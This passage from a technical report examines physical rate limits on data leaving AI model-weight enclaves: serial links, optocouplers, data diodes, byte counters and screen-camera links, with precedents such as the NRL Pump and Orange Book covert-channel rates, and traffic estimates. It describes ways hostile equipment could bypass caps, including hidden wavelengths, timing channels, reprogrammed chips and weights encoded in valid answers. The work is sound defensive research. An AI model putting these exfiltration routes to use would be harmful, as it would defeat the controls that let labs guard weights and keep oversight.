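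| Low-rate plastic-fibre link | About 4,000 bytes/s at 40,000 baud | A slow light detector or an electrical filter | Neither has a sharp upper limit |
| 10 Mbit/s Ethernet | About 1.2 million bytes/s | Interface chips built for one speed | Most similar-looking chips are faster, and so is the cable |
| Fixed-logic byte counter | Any chosen average | The size of the counter and the clock that resets it | Extra resets, and anything the counter does not count |
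| Screen and camera | About 30,000 bytes/s with large QR codes | The camera's resolution and frame rate | The screen can display vastly more than the codes contain |
| Audio tones | 30 to 120 bytes/s | The agreed tones, unless a filter narrows the band | Better speakers and microphones are thousands of times faster |

#### Serial lines with optical isolation

An optical isolator, or optocoupler, replaces a short stretch of the wire with a small light source facing a light detector. Light crosses the gap in one direction only, so the isolator also stops data from returning along the same wire. (Baud, the unit in the table, means pulses per second. With two voltage levels it equals bits per second.)

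The datasheet for the PC817, a common and very cheap optocoupler originally from Sharp, lists a typical cut-off frequency of 80 kHz, the point at which the signal has lost half its power. It gives no maximum, although the typical value seems well matched to a line that needs 57.6 kHz. The speed also depends on a resistor in the receiving circuit. The detector responds in proportion to the light, so it passes on intermediate levels as well as "on" and "off". At a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB, an 80 kHz band has a capacity of about 1.06 million bits per second.

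Manufacturers guarantee in their datasheets that a part will work at its rated speed, so a part that can run twice as fast still meets the specification. The designer of an outbound cap needs assurance that the part will fail above a certain speed, and must usually establish that by testing.

#### Low-rate optical links

Optical fibre avoids electrical leakage, and slow fibre parts are easy to buy. Broadcom's Versatile Link family for plastic fibre includes a receiver rated for 40,000 baud, but also one rated for 5 million baud in the same style of housing, so an inspector would have to check the part number and preferably test the part.

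A designer can slow a receiver further with a filter made of a resistor and a capacitor. Its cut-off frequency is:

cut-off = 1 / (2π × resistance × capacitance)

A low-pass filter made from a 10,000-ohm resistor and a 1-nanofarad capacitor has a cut-off frequency of about 16 kHz. Above the cut-off, the filter weakens the signal gradually. At ten times the cut-off it removes about 99% of the power, a loss of 20 dB, so a signal that started 40 dB above the noise is still 20 dB above it and usable. Adding more filter stages makes the decline steeper. A filter is therefore a useful addition in front of a repeater, but it does not limit the link's rate well on its own.

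The fibre should end inside the limiting device. The MIRI Technical Governance Team points out that malicious equipment could send extra data along a fibre on wavelengths that a monitor does not detect, or by varying the timing or polarisation of the light (the direction in which its waves vibrate). A repeater blocks this extra data by converting the light into one bit per tick and generating new light for the next stretch.

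#### Ethernet at 10 megabits per second

Where legitimate traffic needs about 100 times more capacity, a designer could use 10BASE-T, which runs Ethernet over twisted-pair cable at its original speed. With full-sized packets, it carries about 9.75 megabits (1.2 million bytes) of useful data per second. It uses a separate pair of wires for each direction, so a designer can connect only the outgoing pair. A newer version for factories, 10BASE-T1L, sends both ways over a single pair, so it cannot be made one-way by leaving out a wire.

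A single-speed interface chip limits the rate only if an intruder cannot replace the chips at both ends of the link. The cable would not hold back faster chips, since common Ethernet cable carries signals up to 100 megahertz. Here too, a repeater in the middle of the link would keep the rate low. Office networks in the 1990s widely used such repeaters, called hubs. A 10-megabit hub restored the shape and timing of the signals passing through it, but it repeated traffic in every direction, so a laboratory would need a one-way version.

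#### Byte counters

A fixed-logic byte counter sits on a faster link and blocks it after a set number of bytes, until a clock resets the count. The wiring of the counter's chips determines what it does, so there is no program to change. A 30-bit counter overflows after about 1.07 billion bytes. If it resets once a day, the long-run average is about 12,400 bytes per second, close to the rate of the serial line.

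The counter can pass its whole daily allowance in under a second on a 10-gigabit link, which suits a laboratory that occasionally needs to export a large file quickly. An intruder can send data just as quickly, which leaves much less time to detect the theft. The device has to count everything, including packet headers and empty packets, and it needs protection against extra resets, which renew the allowance just as restarting a token bucket does. These requirements make it harder to build and inspect than a repeater, and it also needs padding to deal with timing.

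#### Screens, cameras and sound

Some designs use a screen and a camera instead of a cable. For example, an enclave could display a series of QR codes to a camera outside. The largest standard code holds 2,953 bytes, so ten codes a second would carry about 236,000 bits per second. But a 4K screen has 8.3 million pixels. With 24 bits of colour per pixel and 60 pictures a second, it can display nearly 12 billion bits per second, about 50,000 times as much as the codes contain. No camera would capture all of that reliably, but a good one could capture far more data than the codes contain.

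The camera therefore has to set the maximum rate. A black-and-white camera that takes one 640-by-480-pixel picture a second in 256 shades of gray records less than 2.5 million bits per second, whatever the screen shows. If the camera were capable of a higher resolution and only set to this one, an attacker could change the setting, as with any other adjustable device.

Sound can also carry data much faster than it does in normal use. A simple audio link uses frequency-shift keying (FSK), in which one tone stands for 0 and another for 1. Early telephone modems sent 300 to 1,200 bits per second this way. The researchers Jiang and Wright used purpose-built ultrasonic equipment to reach 800,000 bits per second across 0.7 metres of air and 180,000 across 6 metres, according to the MIRI Technical Governance Team. An audio link with ordinary speakers and microphones also spreads its signal around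 the room, where another device could pick it up.

Printing has the same weakness. A page of text holds about 3,000 characters, but a letter-sized page at 600 dots per inch has over 33 million dot positions, enough in theory for about 4 million bytes. If a person retypes the page outside the enclave, that person limits the rate, and any fine dot patterns are lost.

These links let staff see that no network cable joins the two sides, and a person can read some of the output. However, they limit the data rate less effectively than a serial line with a repeater, because the equipment can carry much more data than it normally does.

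### Fast in, slow out

An enclave needs to take in large amounts of data, such as training material, signed software and users' documents. The cap applies only to what comes out, so there is no reason to slow the incoming traffic. Most network links, however, carry data at the same speed both ways. A designer can separate the two directions by building two one-way links:

- The inbound link is a fast data diode, a link that physically carries data in one direction only. A laser outside the enclave sends light down a fibre to a detector inside, and the enclave has no laser connected to that fibre.
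- The outbound link runs from the enclave through the limiting element to a receiver outside.

If the inbound fibre carries 10 gigabits per second and the outbound line 115,200 bits per second, data can enter about 87,000 times faster than it can leave.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, experimented with equal caps in both directions on the traffic between AI servers, as a way for outsiders to confirm that nobody was using the servers to train a new model. Traffic stayed under a proposed limit of 1 megabyte per second while the servers were answering users, but first loading the model onto the chips exceeded it. Separate links for each direction would let a laboratory load a model at full speed without raising the outbound cap.

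The inbound link must not be able to carry data out of the enclave, because a fast return path would let data bypass the slow link. Ordinary fibre modules contain both a laser and a detector, so the enclave's module should have its laser removed. Modules that use two wavelengths to send both ways along a single fibre are unsuitable. Some detectors can also emit faint light if someone forces a current through them. An optical isolator, a fibre-network component that passes light in only one direction, would block this light.

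Two one-way links are less convenient than a normal connection because most network software expects the receiver to confirm what it has received, and those confirmations must either use the slow link or be omitted. The arrangement is meant only to keep the cap on outgoing data from restricting other traffic. It does not stop an outside intruder from sending instructions into the enclave at high speed.

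### Prototypes so far

Every component needed for a slow link is on the market, but there is little public evidence that anyone has assembled one for an AI enclave. The SL5 Task Force's plan includes prototyping after it identifies where current security falls short of SL5.

In January 2026, Luis Cosio, a co-author of the SL5 Standard, wrote on Hacker News (as luiscosio) that "we're prototyping" air-gapped or very low-bandwidth gateways to AI models, with serial, optical and audio channels among the candidates. He was replying to a reader who argued that locking up weights was futile because attackers could always learn from a model by querying it. Cosio agreed that unrestricted access was part of the problem and gave it as a reason to explore narrow channels. He said the aim was to work out what access might look like for much more capable models, rather than to be practical for today's.

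The speed of current models explains his caution. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a single AI chip serving the model DeepSeek-R1 can output up to roughly 10,000 tokens per second. They also estimate two bytes per token, so one chip could produce up to about 20,000 bytes per second, more than a 115,200-baud line can carry.

A very capable model might not need to send the full text of its answers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests that the most capable models could communicate only by answering questions within a strict bit limit, while a weaker model outside the enclave wrote the full text. If an exchange took ten yes-or-no answers, even a 300-bit-per-second audio link could carry 30 exchanges a second. This calculation doesn't show whether such short answers would be useful for research.

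Cosio's comment links to a project on "constrained and minimal inference pathways". This is evidently "Minimal SL5 Inference Runtime & I/O", which the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) lists with Cosio as mentor. SPAR pairs aspiring researchers with experienced mentors for three-month, part-time projects. The team was to build a minimal program for running a model, plus one or two unusual ways of getting data in and out without a network, such as serial, optical or audio FSK links, or "maybe even printing". It would then assess the design against weight theft, sabotage and hidden data transfers, and measure how much smaller its attack surface was than that of standard AI software.

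The spring round ran from 16 February to 16 May 2026, according to SPAR. No results from Cosio's project appear to be public as of early October, so it is unclear which links the team built, if any, or how fast they were. The same round offered a project led by Gabriel Kulp, a RAND researcher acting in a personal capacity, to build a complete demonstration of secure, air-gapped work with frontier models. The project's summary does not mention a slow link.

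The study by Sarbakysh and Moskvin, also from SPAR, does have results, published in July 2026, but it tested software monitoring. They connected two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, and installed a program that reported the servers' network traffic. Training traffic between the servers averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes per second, far above the proposed limit. The program took a reading only every 15 seconds, so it could not show individual bursts, which last milliseconds.

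The study also mentions a 2026 prototype by the organisation Amodo that limits traffic using network cards with their own processors. These cards run firmware, so they belong with the reprogrammable devices rather than the fixed ones. Both projects support the idea that limits on AI traffic are workable, but neither tested whether hostile equipment at both ends could exceed a physical cap.

That test would not require an AI model or a data centre. An engineer could connect a signal generator to one side of a repeater and a sensitive receiver to the other, then measure how much information gets through beyond one bit per tick.

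## Precedents in high-assurance systems

Armed forces, power companies and arms inspectors have all built equipment that restricts how data enters or leaves a sensitive system. Some of it resembles a slow link for model weights, with serial lines, optical isolators and boxes that delay messages, but most of it fixes the direction of the data or restricts what a message may contain. Where the equipment limits the data rate, the secrets it protects are usually short enough to leak in minutes despite the limit. The nearest precedent for a deliberate cap on bulk data comes from US export rules on AI chips, which were not meant to prevent theft.

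### The Orange Book and covert channels

The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, gave numerical guidance on leaks. It set criteria for grading computers that held information at several levels of classification at once. On such a computer, a program with access to secret files might contain a Trojan horse, hidden code that works for someone else. The operating system stops the program from writing secrets into an unclassified file, so the Trojan horse needs a covert channel, a path that carries information although nobody intended it to. For example, it could fill a shared disk or leave space on it while an unclassified program checks which. It could also vary how heavily it uses the processor, which the unclassified program can detect from changes in its own response times.

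The guidance gives three rates:

- Above 100 bits per second, a covert channel counts as "high", because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that rate. The Department thought it inappropriate to call a computer secure if it could leak information as fast as a common device normally put it out.
- Below 1 bit per second, a channel is "acceptable in most application environments".
- Above 1 bit in 10 seconds, the system should, wherever possible, be able to record the channel's use, so that administrators can detect a significant leak.

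Slow leaks were accepted because any computer of this kind has many slow covert channels built deep into its design, and closing them also slows legitimate work. The figures are advice to developers, separate from the book's graded requirements. For the higher grades, developers had to search for covert channels and measure or estimate the maximum rate of each.

The size of the secret determines what these rates mean in practice:

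| Secret | At 1 bit/s | At 100 bit/s | At 115,200 bit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key (256 bits) | About 4 minutes | 2.6 seconds | 0.002 seconds |
| Page of text (3,000 characters) | Nearly 7 hours | 4 minutes | 0.2 seconds |
| 1 TB model | About 250,000 years | About 2,500 years | 2.2 years |

Even at the "acceptable" rate, an encryption key could leak in about four minutes. A fixed-clock repeater at 115,200 bits per second runs more than a thousand times faster than the "high" threshold, yet the weights would still take over two years to pass through it. A laboratory that copied the Orange Book's figures would therefore severely restrict its legitimate traffic for very little benefit.

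The MIRI Technical Governance Team starts from the size of the file and calculates that a model with 70 billion parameters, at one byte each, would take more than three years to leave a data centre at 5,000 bits per second. Although that is 50 times the rate the Orange Book called high, inspectors who can tolerate leaks at that rate need far cheaper defences than inspectors who must stop every signal.

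The Orange Book's method is more useful for a weight enclave than its numbers are. It required system developers to assign each leak a maximum rate and decide how much leakage to accept, and a laboratory would set an outbound cap the same way. But developers lowered the rates mainly by redesigning software or adding delay and noise, so the book is not a precedent for a physical rate limiter.

### Short secrets and long files

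A maximum rate can be a misleading measure when the secret is short. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, showed this with an imaginary channel that slows down as it goes. The first bit takes one tick of a clock, the second takes two, the third takes four, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2^n − 1 ticks, so the average rate is:

n / (2^n − 1) bits per tick

As n grows, this falls towards zero, and the channel's capacity is exactly zero. Yet a four-bit message gets through without error in 15 ticks. Moskowitz and Kang, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, proposed adding a "small message criterion", which states how many bits may leak in a given time and how accurately.

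A channel's capacity is the rate at which it can carry data in the long run, and Moskowitz and Kang accepted it as an adequate measure for very long files sent over a long period. Model weights fit that description, so a laboratory can express their protection as a single rate. The same rate offers little protection for short secrets, such as a password or the algorithmic insights that RAND treats as a separate problem from weights.

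They also criticised the Orange Book for calling a channel's capacity its "bandwidth". The SL5 Standard's "physical bandwidth limitation" has the same ambiguity, and a designer who took it literally might limit only the range of frequencies.

To reduce a covert channel's capacity, a designer can make each signal take longer or make it less reliable. Both can burden legitimate users. Moskowitz and Kang gave the example of a shared database in which every user must agree to an update. A Trojan horse acting for one user can signal 1 by vetoing an update and 0 by agreeing. The system can obscure the signal by adding random vetoes. With 15 users and a 20% chance of a veto from each, their formulas give a leak of about 0.03 bits per vote, down from 1 bit, but a legitimate update then takes 28 attempts on average. By contrast, a fixed outbound cap has little effect on legitimate users until their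 traffic approaches the limit.

### The Naval Research Laboratory's Pump

The Pump, a design from Kang and Moskowitz's *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (1993), addresses a leak through the timing of acknowledgements. An unclassified system, "Low", sends messages to a classified one, "High", which security rules allow. But High must acknowledge a message for Low to know that it has arrived, and a Trojan horse in High can encode secrets in when it sends the acknowledgements.

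One remedy is to limit the rate of acknowledgements until the leak meets the Orange Book's guidance. Kang and Moskowitz noted that this would slow the whole system whenever it could otherwise handle more traffic. They proposed placing a trusted device between the two systems, with a buffer that holds n messages:

1. Low sends a message to the Pump.
2. The Pump stores the message and sends Low an acknowledgement.
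3. The Pump separately delivers the message to High, and deletes its copy when High acknowledges it.

While the buffer has space, the Pump acknowledges each of Low's messages after a fixed handling time, O, which High cannot affect. But a Trojan horse in High can refuse messages until the buffer is full. The Pump must then wait for High to take a message before it can store the next one, so High again controls when Low receives its acknowledgement.

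Suppose the shortest delay that High can produce is α. In each interval of length α, an acknowledgement either arrives or does not, so High can send at most one bit per interval. Since α cannot be shorter than O:

worst-case leak without random delays = 1 / O

The Pump reduces this leakage by adding a random delay to each acknowledgement. It keeps a running average of how long High took to accept each of its last m messages, and chooses the delays so that Low waits about that long on average. This barely slows honest users, because Low could not keep sending messages faster than High accepts them anyway. If a Trojan horse stalls to fill the buffer, the average rises, which also slows the acknowledgements that carry its signal.

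The random delays have no upper limit. If they had one, High could send an unmistakable signal by waiting longer than the maximum. With m at least as large as n, Kang and Moskowitz arrived at:

worst-case leak with random delays = 1 / (n × O)

If the Pump takes a millisecond to handle a message and holds 100 messages, the worst-case leak falls from 1,000 bits per second to 10.

The argument for this bound is incomplete. A Trojan horse could also signal by shifting the running average without filling the buffer, and Kang and Moskowitz gave only qualitative reasons to expect the bound to hold for that strategy. They and their colleagues later derived an upper bound by modelling the Pump in certain situations as a communication system with feedback (Gorantla, Kadloor et al., 2012).

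The laboratory finished a hardware version in January 2004. *The Pump*, a slide presentation by Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck, reported that about 60 were in use, that each cost defence customers $3,000, and that the Navy had accredited the device. Military users have therefore trusted a separate box to keep a leak below a calculated rate. The box contained two microprocessors and took its list of permitted connections from an administrator's workstation, so it depended on correct software much more than a fixed-clock repeater would.

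The Pump's designers, by contrast, required that security not reduce the data transfer rate at all. Messages could pass through at network speed because they were travelling towards the secrets.

For an AI enclave, the Pump is most relevant to the fast inbound link, where ordinary network software relies on acknowledgements. At 10 gigabits per second, 1,500-byte packets can arrive about 833,000 times a second. If each packet received its own acknowledgement, the worst-case timing leak would be about 833,000 bits per second, about seven times the capacity of a 115,200-bit-per-second outbound link. A Pump with room for 10,000 packets, or 15 megabytes, would reduce the worst-case leak to about 83 bits per second.

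### Data diodes in industry

A data diode limits the direction of data flow but not its speed. An enclave would use one to bring data in, but factories and power stations usually point theirs outwards, so that readings from pumps and turbines can reach the company's office network but commands from that network cannot get in. OPSWAT's product datasheet, *MetaDefender Optical Diode* (2025), lists security rules for nuclear plants and electricity grids among those the product helps to meet. Plant operators mainly want to prevent sabotage and are content for the readings to leave as fast as possible. A diode installed this way on a weight enclave would block incoming commands but let the weights out at full speed.

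Some industrial diodes are slow by network standards. The datasheet for OPSWAT's *MetaDefender Optical Diode SE* lists maximum rates of 5 and 15 megabits per second for its two models, and serial speeds from 9,600 to 115,200 baud. It does not identify the part that sets the maximum, which a buyer who wanted a guaranteed cap would need to know. Both models are listed with the same dimensions, weight and power consumption, so the difference in speed could well be due to firmware.

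Other diodes let the customer set the speed. HighSecLabs (2022) sells an optical diode for RS-232 serial lines and advertises that users can configure the baud rate "to fit any architecture". The product can also block messages that do not match a set of rules, so it limits content as well as direction. Neither vendor presents a low rate as a security feature, and extra speed is an advantage for their customers.

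### Tinfoil Chat

Tinfoil Chat is a free messaging program that relies on home-made serial diodes. Markus Ottela began developing it in 2012 (Ottela, 2019, *TFC*). The program divides each user's messaging among three computers. The user types messages on the first, which encrypts them. The second is connected to the internet and handles only encrypted text. The third decrypts and displays incoming messages. One diode carries data from the first computer to the second, and another from the second to the third.

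An intruder from the internet can therefore take over the second computer but has no path back to the first. The intruder may be able to infect the third, which does hold secrets, but that computer has no network path out.

Each diode uses an optocoupler between two USB-to-serial adapters. Leaving out the return wire would be easier, but TFC's *FAQ* explains that a user cannot be sure how the serial chip behaves, and that a compromised chip might send data through a pin meant for receiving. According to the project's building instructions, *TTL Data Diode (breadboard)*, the optical gap blocks the return path even if an attacker reprograms both serial interfaces. The same reasoning supports putting an enclave's limiting element outside the equipment at either end.

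The project's developers estimate that a well-built unit can sustain about 1 megabit per second. Build quality affects the error rate, and users are told to experiment with the speed setting. The diode's central component, the HCPL-7723 optocoupler, is rated for 50 million baud, so an attacker with better electronics at each end could probably send data much faster.

| Diode | Ordinary rate | What sets it | Time to carry 1 TB |
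|---|---|---|---|
| OPSWAT SE15 | Up to 15 Mbit/s | Not specified | About 6 days |
| OPSWAT SE5 | Up to 5 Mbit/s | Not specified | About 19 days |
| Tinfoil Chat | About 1 Mbit/s | User's setting and quality of construction | About 93 days |
| Serial line at 115,200 baud | 11,520 bytes/s | User's setting | Under 3 years |

Ottela, posting as maqp (2026) in *Tinfoil Chat (TFC)*, stresses that the diode enforces only the direction of the data and does not monitor, validate or change it. He also acknowledges that if an attacker compromises the first computer during installation, that computer can send out its encryption keys. An SL5 design has to assume that such a compromise has already happened. At 1 megabit per second, a 256-bit key leaves in about a quarter of a millisecond, so slowing the diode would not help Tinfoil Chat.

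The program also has an optional mode that sends a constant stream of packets, filling the gaps with noise to hide when and how much the user is communicating. This is a working example of the padding that a message-based slow link needs. The program can also run on three virtual machines on one computer instead of three separate computers. Ottela warns that in this version, the software that moves data between the virtual machines reports when its queue is full, which gives an attacker a covert return channel. The Pump's designers faced the same weakness.

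Tinfoil Chat has had no independent audit, by Ottela's own account, so it is better evidence that such links are practical than that they are secure.

### RAND's secure inference data centres

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes using diodes to protect model weights directly. It describes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models, divided into strictly separated areas with one-way diodes controlling the direction of traffic between them. Formally verified protocols govern exchanges across the boundaries. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design meets its specification, whereas testing can only check particular cases.

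RAND's approach covers the design from overall concept to circuits and keeps features to a minimum. The drawbacks are limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It says operators could build them now from proven technologies, and calls for detailed design and prototyping to begin.

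The published summary does not mention a limit on the output rate, though the detailed design may include one. A cap would be consistent with RAND's 2024 security levels, which list hardware-enforced output limits among the measures for SL4 and above. It would also limit a kind of leak that diodes and verified protocols can allow. An inference facility has to send answers out, and an intruder who controls the model's server can encode pieces of the weights in answers that follow the protocol, so a proof that every message has the right format does not rule out this leak. A proof could also cover the rate limit if the specification included one and the hardware's clock were trustworthy.

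### Information barriers in warhead verification

Arms inspectors can limit output more drastically. To check whether a container holds a nuclear warhead, they can measure its radiation, but the full measurement would reveal secrets of the warhead's design. An information barrier takes the measurement inside a closed system, compares it with criteria both sides have agreed on, and displays only whether it passes, typically as a green or red light.

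In 2000, US laboratories demonstrated such a system to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos. It checked six properties of the plutonium in a closed container, including whether it was weapons grade and whether its mass exceeded a threshold. The United Kingdom and Norway later developed a simpler barrier together.

Six red-or-green lights can convey at most six bits per measurement. If each measurement took ten minutes, the rate would be 0.01 bits per second, and leaking a terabyte would take about 25 million years. These figures hold only if each light has just two states. A hostile computer inside the barrier could send more by flickering the lights or varying their brightness, so the output stage has to hold each light steady, much as the flip-flop in a fixed-clock repeater holds each bit.

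The barrier gets its very low rate by fixing the question in advance. An enclave could do the same for a few tasks, such as reporting whether a model passed a safety test. But most research uses of a model require answers that nobody can list beforehand.

Warhead inspection also suggests a general way to build trust in a device. The host country worries that the information barrier will leak secrets, and the inspectors worry that it will pass a fake warhead. One way to satisfy both is to build several identical units, choose one at random for use, and take the others apart to examine them. If an attacker has altered one unit in ten, the altered unit has a 10% chance of going into service and a 90% chance of being examined. A laboratory could check its repeaters this way, because they are cheap enough to destroy. The method fails if the attacker has altered all ten in a way that the examiners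 cannot recognise.

### Limits on links between AI chips

In October 2022, the US government restricted exports to China of chips that combined high computing performance with fast connections to other chips, setting the connection threshold at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the connection speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, and said that customers could not reprogram it to exceed the limit. It later made a similar version of the H100. These chips are a precedent for capping a bulk data rate in hardware in a product sold in large numbers.

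The cap was meant to make large training clusters less efficient, not to contain data, and it was far too high to keep a model from leaving quickly. At 400 gigabytes per second, a 1 TB model crosses the link in 2.5 seconds. Customers also adapted to the cap. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800 chips, the reduced version of the H100, and arranged the computation to suit the slower links. In October 2023, the US government dropped connection speed as a criterion and based its limits on computing performance.

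The new rules also invited proposals for technical ways to prevent large numbers of exported chips from working together. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND responded in January 2024 with a working paper that included a "fixed set" design. Chips in an approved group would communicate with each other at high speed, but their links to chips outside the group would be restricted. A buyer could then use a small cluster without being able to combine many such clusters into a supercomputer. Each chip would have to recognise its approved partners, so the limit would depend on the chip's own security features, and the owner would have both possession of the chip and a motive to defeat them.

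No chipmaker appears to have announced a product that works this way. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, focuses on verifying where chips are. Researchers who study international agreements have kept the idea of limiting connections, but they apply the limit to the network between servers instead of to the chip. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment, which is part of this work, used a limit of 1 megabyte per second. A 1 TB model would take nearly 12 days to transfer at that speed, so a cap designed to prevent training could also delay theft.

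Another branch of the same research explores recording traffic without slowing it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes taps on every wire between a computing cluster and the outside world. The taps would compute hashes, short fingerprints of the data, so that an auditor could later demand the original data and check it against them. This check cannot reveal signals hidden in the data's timing or electrical waveform, so a "Secure Gateway Device" would erase those, along with data hidden in network headers. A similar device could remove such hidden signals from traffic entering a slow link, but it would not limit how much data passes through.

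The A800 shows that manufacturers can fix a lower data rate in hardware, and the Pump shows that a defence organisation will accept a calculated leak. Neither shows how an organisation would work behind a link so slow that a terabyte would take months to copy out. Industrial diodes don't show this either, because their users can buy a faster model when traffic grows. A laboratory with an outbound cap could not do that without weakening its protection, and there is no public record of how staff would cope when the link was full.

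## How much legitimate traffic still has to get out

A laboratory cannot set the outbound cap below its average traffic, so it must first know how much data its work sends out. Anthropic worked this out when it introduced its egress limits but has not published the figures. Outsiders have to estimate the amount from a few public numbers and many assumptions.

### The size of each kind of traffic

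Most of what a language model sends out is text. A token averages about four characters of English, so plain text takes about 4 bytes per token. (Sarbakysh and Moskvin's two bytes per token would be enough to send each token's number in the model's vocabulary instead of its letters.)

The table shows roughly how much traffic of each type an enclave might produce and how long each type would take to send over a 115,200-baud serial line carrying 11,520 bytes per second. The sizes are based on the assumptions listed beside them, and real ones could easily be several times larger or smaller.

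| Traffic | Size | Assumption | Time on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| One page of text | 3 KB | 500 words at 6 bytes each | 0.26 seconds |
| One image | 1 MB | Ordinary compressed photograph | 1.4 minutes |
| 30 minutes of speech | 5.4 MB | 24 kilobits per second | 8 minutes |
| 30 minutes of video | 560 MB | 2.5 megabits per second | 14 hours |
| One agent's output for a day | 17 MB | 50 tokens per second without a break | 25 minutes |
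| Full metrics from 10,000 AI chips for a day | 69 GB | 100 readings per chip every 10 seconds, 8 bytes each | 69 days |
| Summary metrics for a day | 12 MB | 1,000 readings a minute, 8 bytes each | 17 minutes |
| Progress record of a training run | 8 MB | 20 measurements at each of 100,000 steps, 4 bytes each | 12 minutes |
| A model's internal values for one token | 3.3 MB | 100 layers of 16,384 values, 2 bytes each | 5 minutes |
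| Acknowledgements for 1 TB of incoming data | 14 GB | One 40-byte reply per two packets | 14 days |
| Gradients for one training step | 1 TB | 500 billion parameters, 2 bytes each | 2.8 years |
| Training checkpoint | 7 TB | 500 billion parameters, 14 bytes each | 19 years |

The amount of traffic a public service sends depends more on its mix of text, sound and pictures than on the number of words. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an average user generates ten 500-word pages a day. Heavier profiles add one image and 30 minutes of speech. At the sizes in the table, the text comes to 30 KB, the image to 1 MB and the speech to 5.4 MB, so speech makes up more than 80% of the traffic. The heaviest profile adds live video, which is still hypothetical as an everyday use, and sending it to a single viewer over the serial line would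 take longer than the video lasts.

An enclave can avoid most of this traffic by sending speech as text, which a less sensitive model outside could read aloud. Half an hour of speech at 150 words a minute is 4,500 words, or 27 KB of text, which is 1/200 the size of the audio.

AI agents are models that work through a task on their own by issuing tool calls, such as instructions to run a program or search a folder. Under the SL5 Standard, the program runs outside the enclave, so every tool call and every line of code has to cross the slow outbound link. The results come back over the fast inbound link and use none of the outbound capacity.

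Operators can keep most logs and metrics inside the enclave and send out only summaries and alarms. The laboratory will want a copy of the security logs outside, however, because an intruder who controls the enclave's computers could alter any logs stored there.

Research results vary greatly in size. A test score takes a few bytes, and a detailed record of a training run takes minutes to send. But researchers who study a model's internal workings need the values it computes at every layer. For one token, these can be 800,000 times larger than the token's text, so that work has to happen inside the enclave.

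The last two rows are impractical over a slow link because, like theft, they require sending at least as many numbers as the model has weights. Gradients are the numbers used to adjust the weights during training, and there is one for each weight. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a training run, and it contains the weights along with several other numbers for each one. Any link fast enough to send checkpoints routinely would also be fast enough for someone to steal the model.

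### Researchers, agents and the public

If 1,000 researchers in the SL5 Network outside the enclave each read 300 KB of model output a day, together they need 0.3 GB a day. Few people would read more than that, since 300 KB is 100 pages, or about three and a half hours of reading at 240 words a minute. The serial line carries about 2,900 tokens per second, or 1 GB a day, which is more than three times what the researchers need.

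This estimate counts only what people read, but much of what agents write goes to other programs. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Roy Rinberg made a rough estimate from the usage of about 20 colleagues in AI safety research. Their agents and other programs that called models accounted for about 5 GB of outgoing data a week in total, and about 20 times as much incoming data. The outgoing data comes to about 36 MB per person per day, 120 times the reading allowance. A thousand such researchers would need 36 GB a day, far more than the serial line can carry.

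A laboratory that automates its research may run more agents than it has staff. Anthropic reported 30,000 agents in September 2026 for its main internal platform. If they all ran at once and each wrote 50 tokens per second (an assumption), their output would be:

30,000 × 50 × 4 = 6 million bytes per second

That is 48 megabits per second, or 518 GB a day. The figure is probably too high for 30,000 agents, since they spend part of their time waiting for programs to finish. But the number of agents could grow quickly. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that one chip serving DeepSeek-R1 can generate 10,000 tokens per second. At that rate, about 150 chips could generate all of this text, and large laboratories have many thousands. A larger model would need more chips for the same output.

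Rinberg estimated that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day for the public, which needs about 93 megabits per second on average. The estimate is probably too low because its footnote contains an error. Rinberg started from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models and handled about 1 trillion tokens a day in November 2025. At two bytes per token, that is 2 TB, but the footnote has 500 GB. Rinberg then assumed that half the tokens were output and that OpenAI produced four times as many as OpenRouter. Correcting the error gives 4 TB a day, or 370 megabits per second.

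A commenter on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* started from Google's figures instead. Google processed about 1 quadrillion tokens in July 2025. If a tenth were output, that is about 7 TB a day. The commenter allowed for growth since then, divided the total among perhaps ten data centres, and estimated 1 to 10 TB per data centre per day. Rinberg largely agreed. The commenter put the size of frontier models in the same range, so a data centre serving the public may send out about as many bytes of text each day as a frontier model contains.

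| User | Data per day | Average rate | 115,200-baud lines needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 researchers, reading only | 0.3 GB | 28 kbit/s | 1 |
| 1,000 researchers with agents, at Rinberg's colleagues' rate | 36 GB | 3.3 Mbit/s | 36 |
| 30,000 agents at 50 tokens per second | 518 GB | 48 Mbit/s | 521 |
| Public service, Rinberg's estimate | 1 TB | 93 Mbit/s | 1,005 |

Spreading a service across ten enclaves would divide the traffic through each link by ten, but an intruder who reached all ten enclaves could still use the combined capacity of their links.

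### Greenblatt's forecast and how it has aged

In a Redwood Research post, Ryan Greenblatt used the economics of training to estimate how many tokens a model would generate. Under Chinchilla scaling, a rule of thumb named after a model that Google's DeepMind built in 2022, a laboratory gets the most from its training budget with about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. Greenblatt argued that a laboratory's best model would probably generate at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens as it had trained on, and perhaps far fewer, because a laboratory that expected heavier use would do better to spend more on training.

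If a model generates as many tokens as it trained on, it generates 20 per parameter. At 4 bytes per token and 2 bytes per parameter, the text is 40 times the size of the weights. Greenblatt hoped that compression could reduce text to 0.1 bits per token, which he called optimistic. The text would then be an eighth the size of the weights.

He also worked an example for "GPT-6", by which he meant a hypothetical model trained with 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4, rather than the product that OpenAI later gave that name:

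- Weights: 100 TB, assuming that GPT-4 takes up 1 TB and each generation is ten times larger.
- Output: a 100,000-token book for each of 8 billion people, or 8 × 10^14 tokens.
- Compressed output: 8 × 10^14 × 0.1 bits, or 10 TB.

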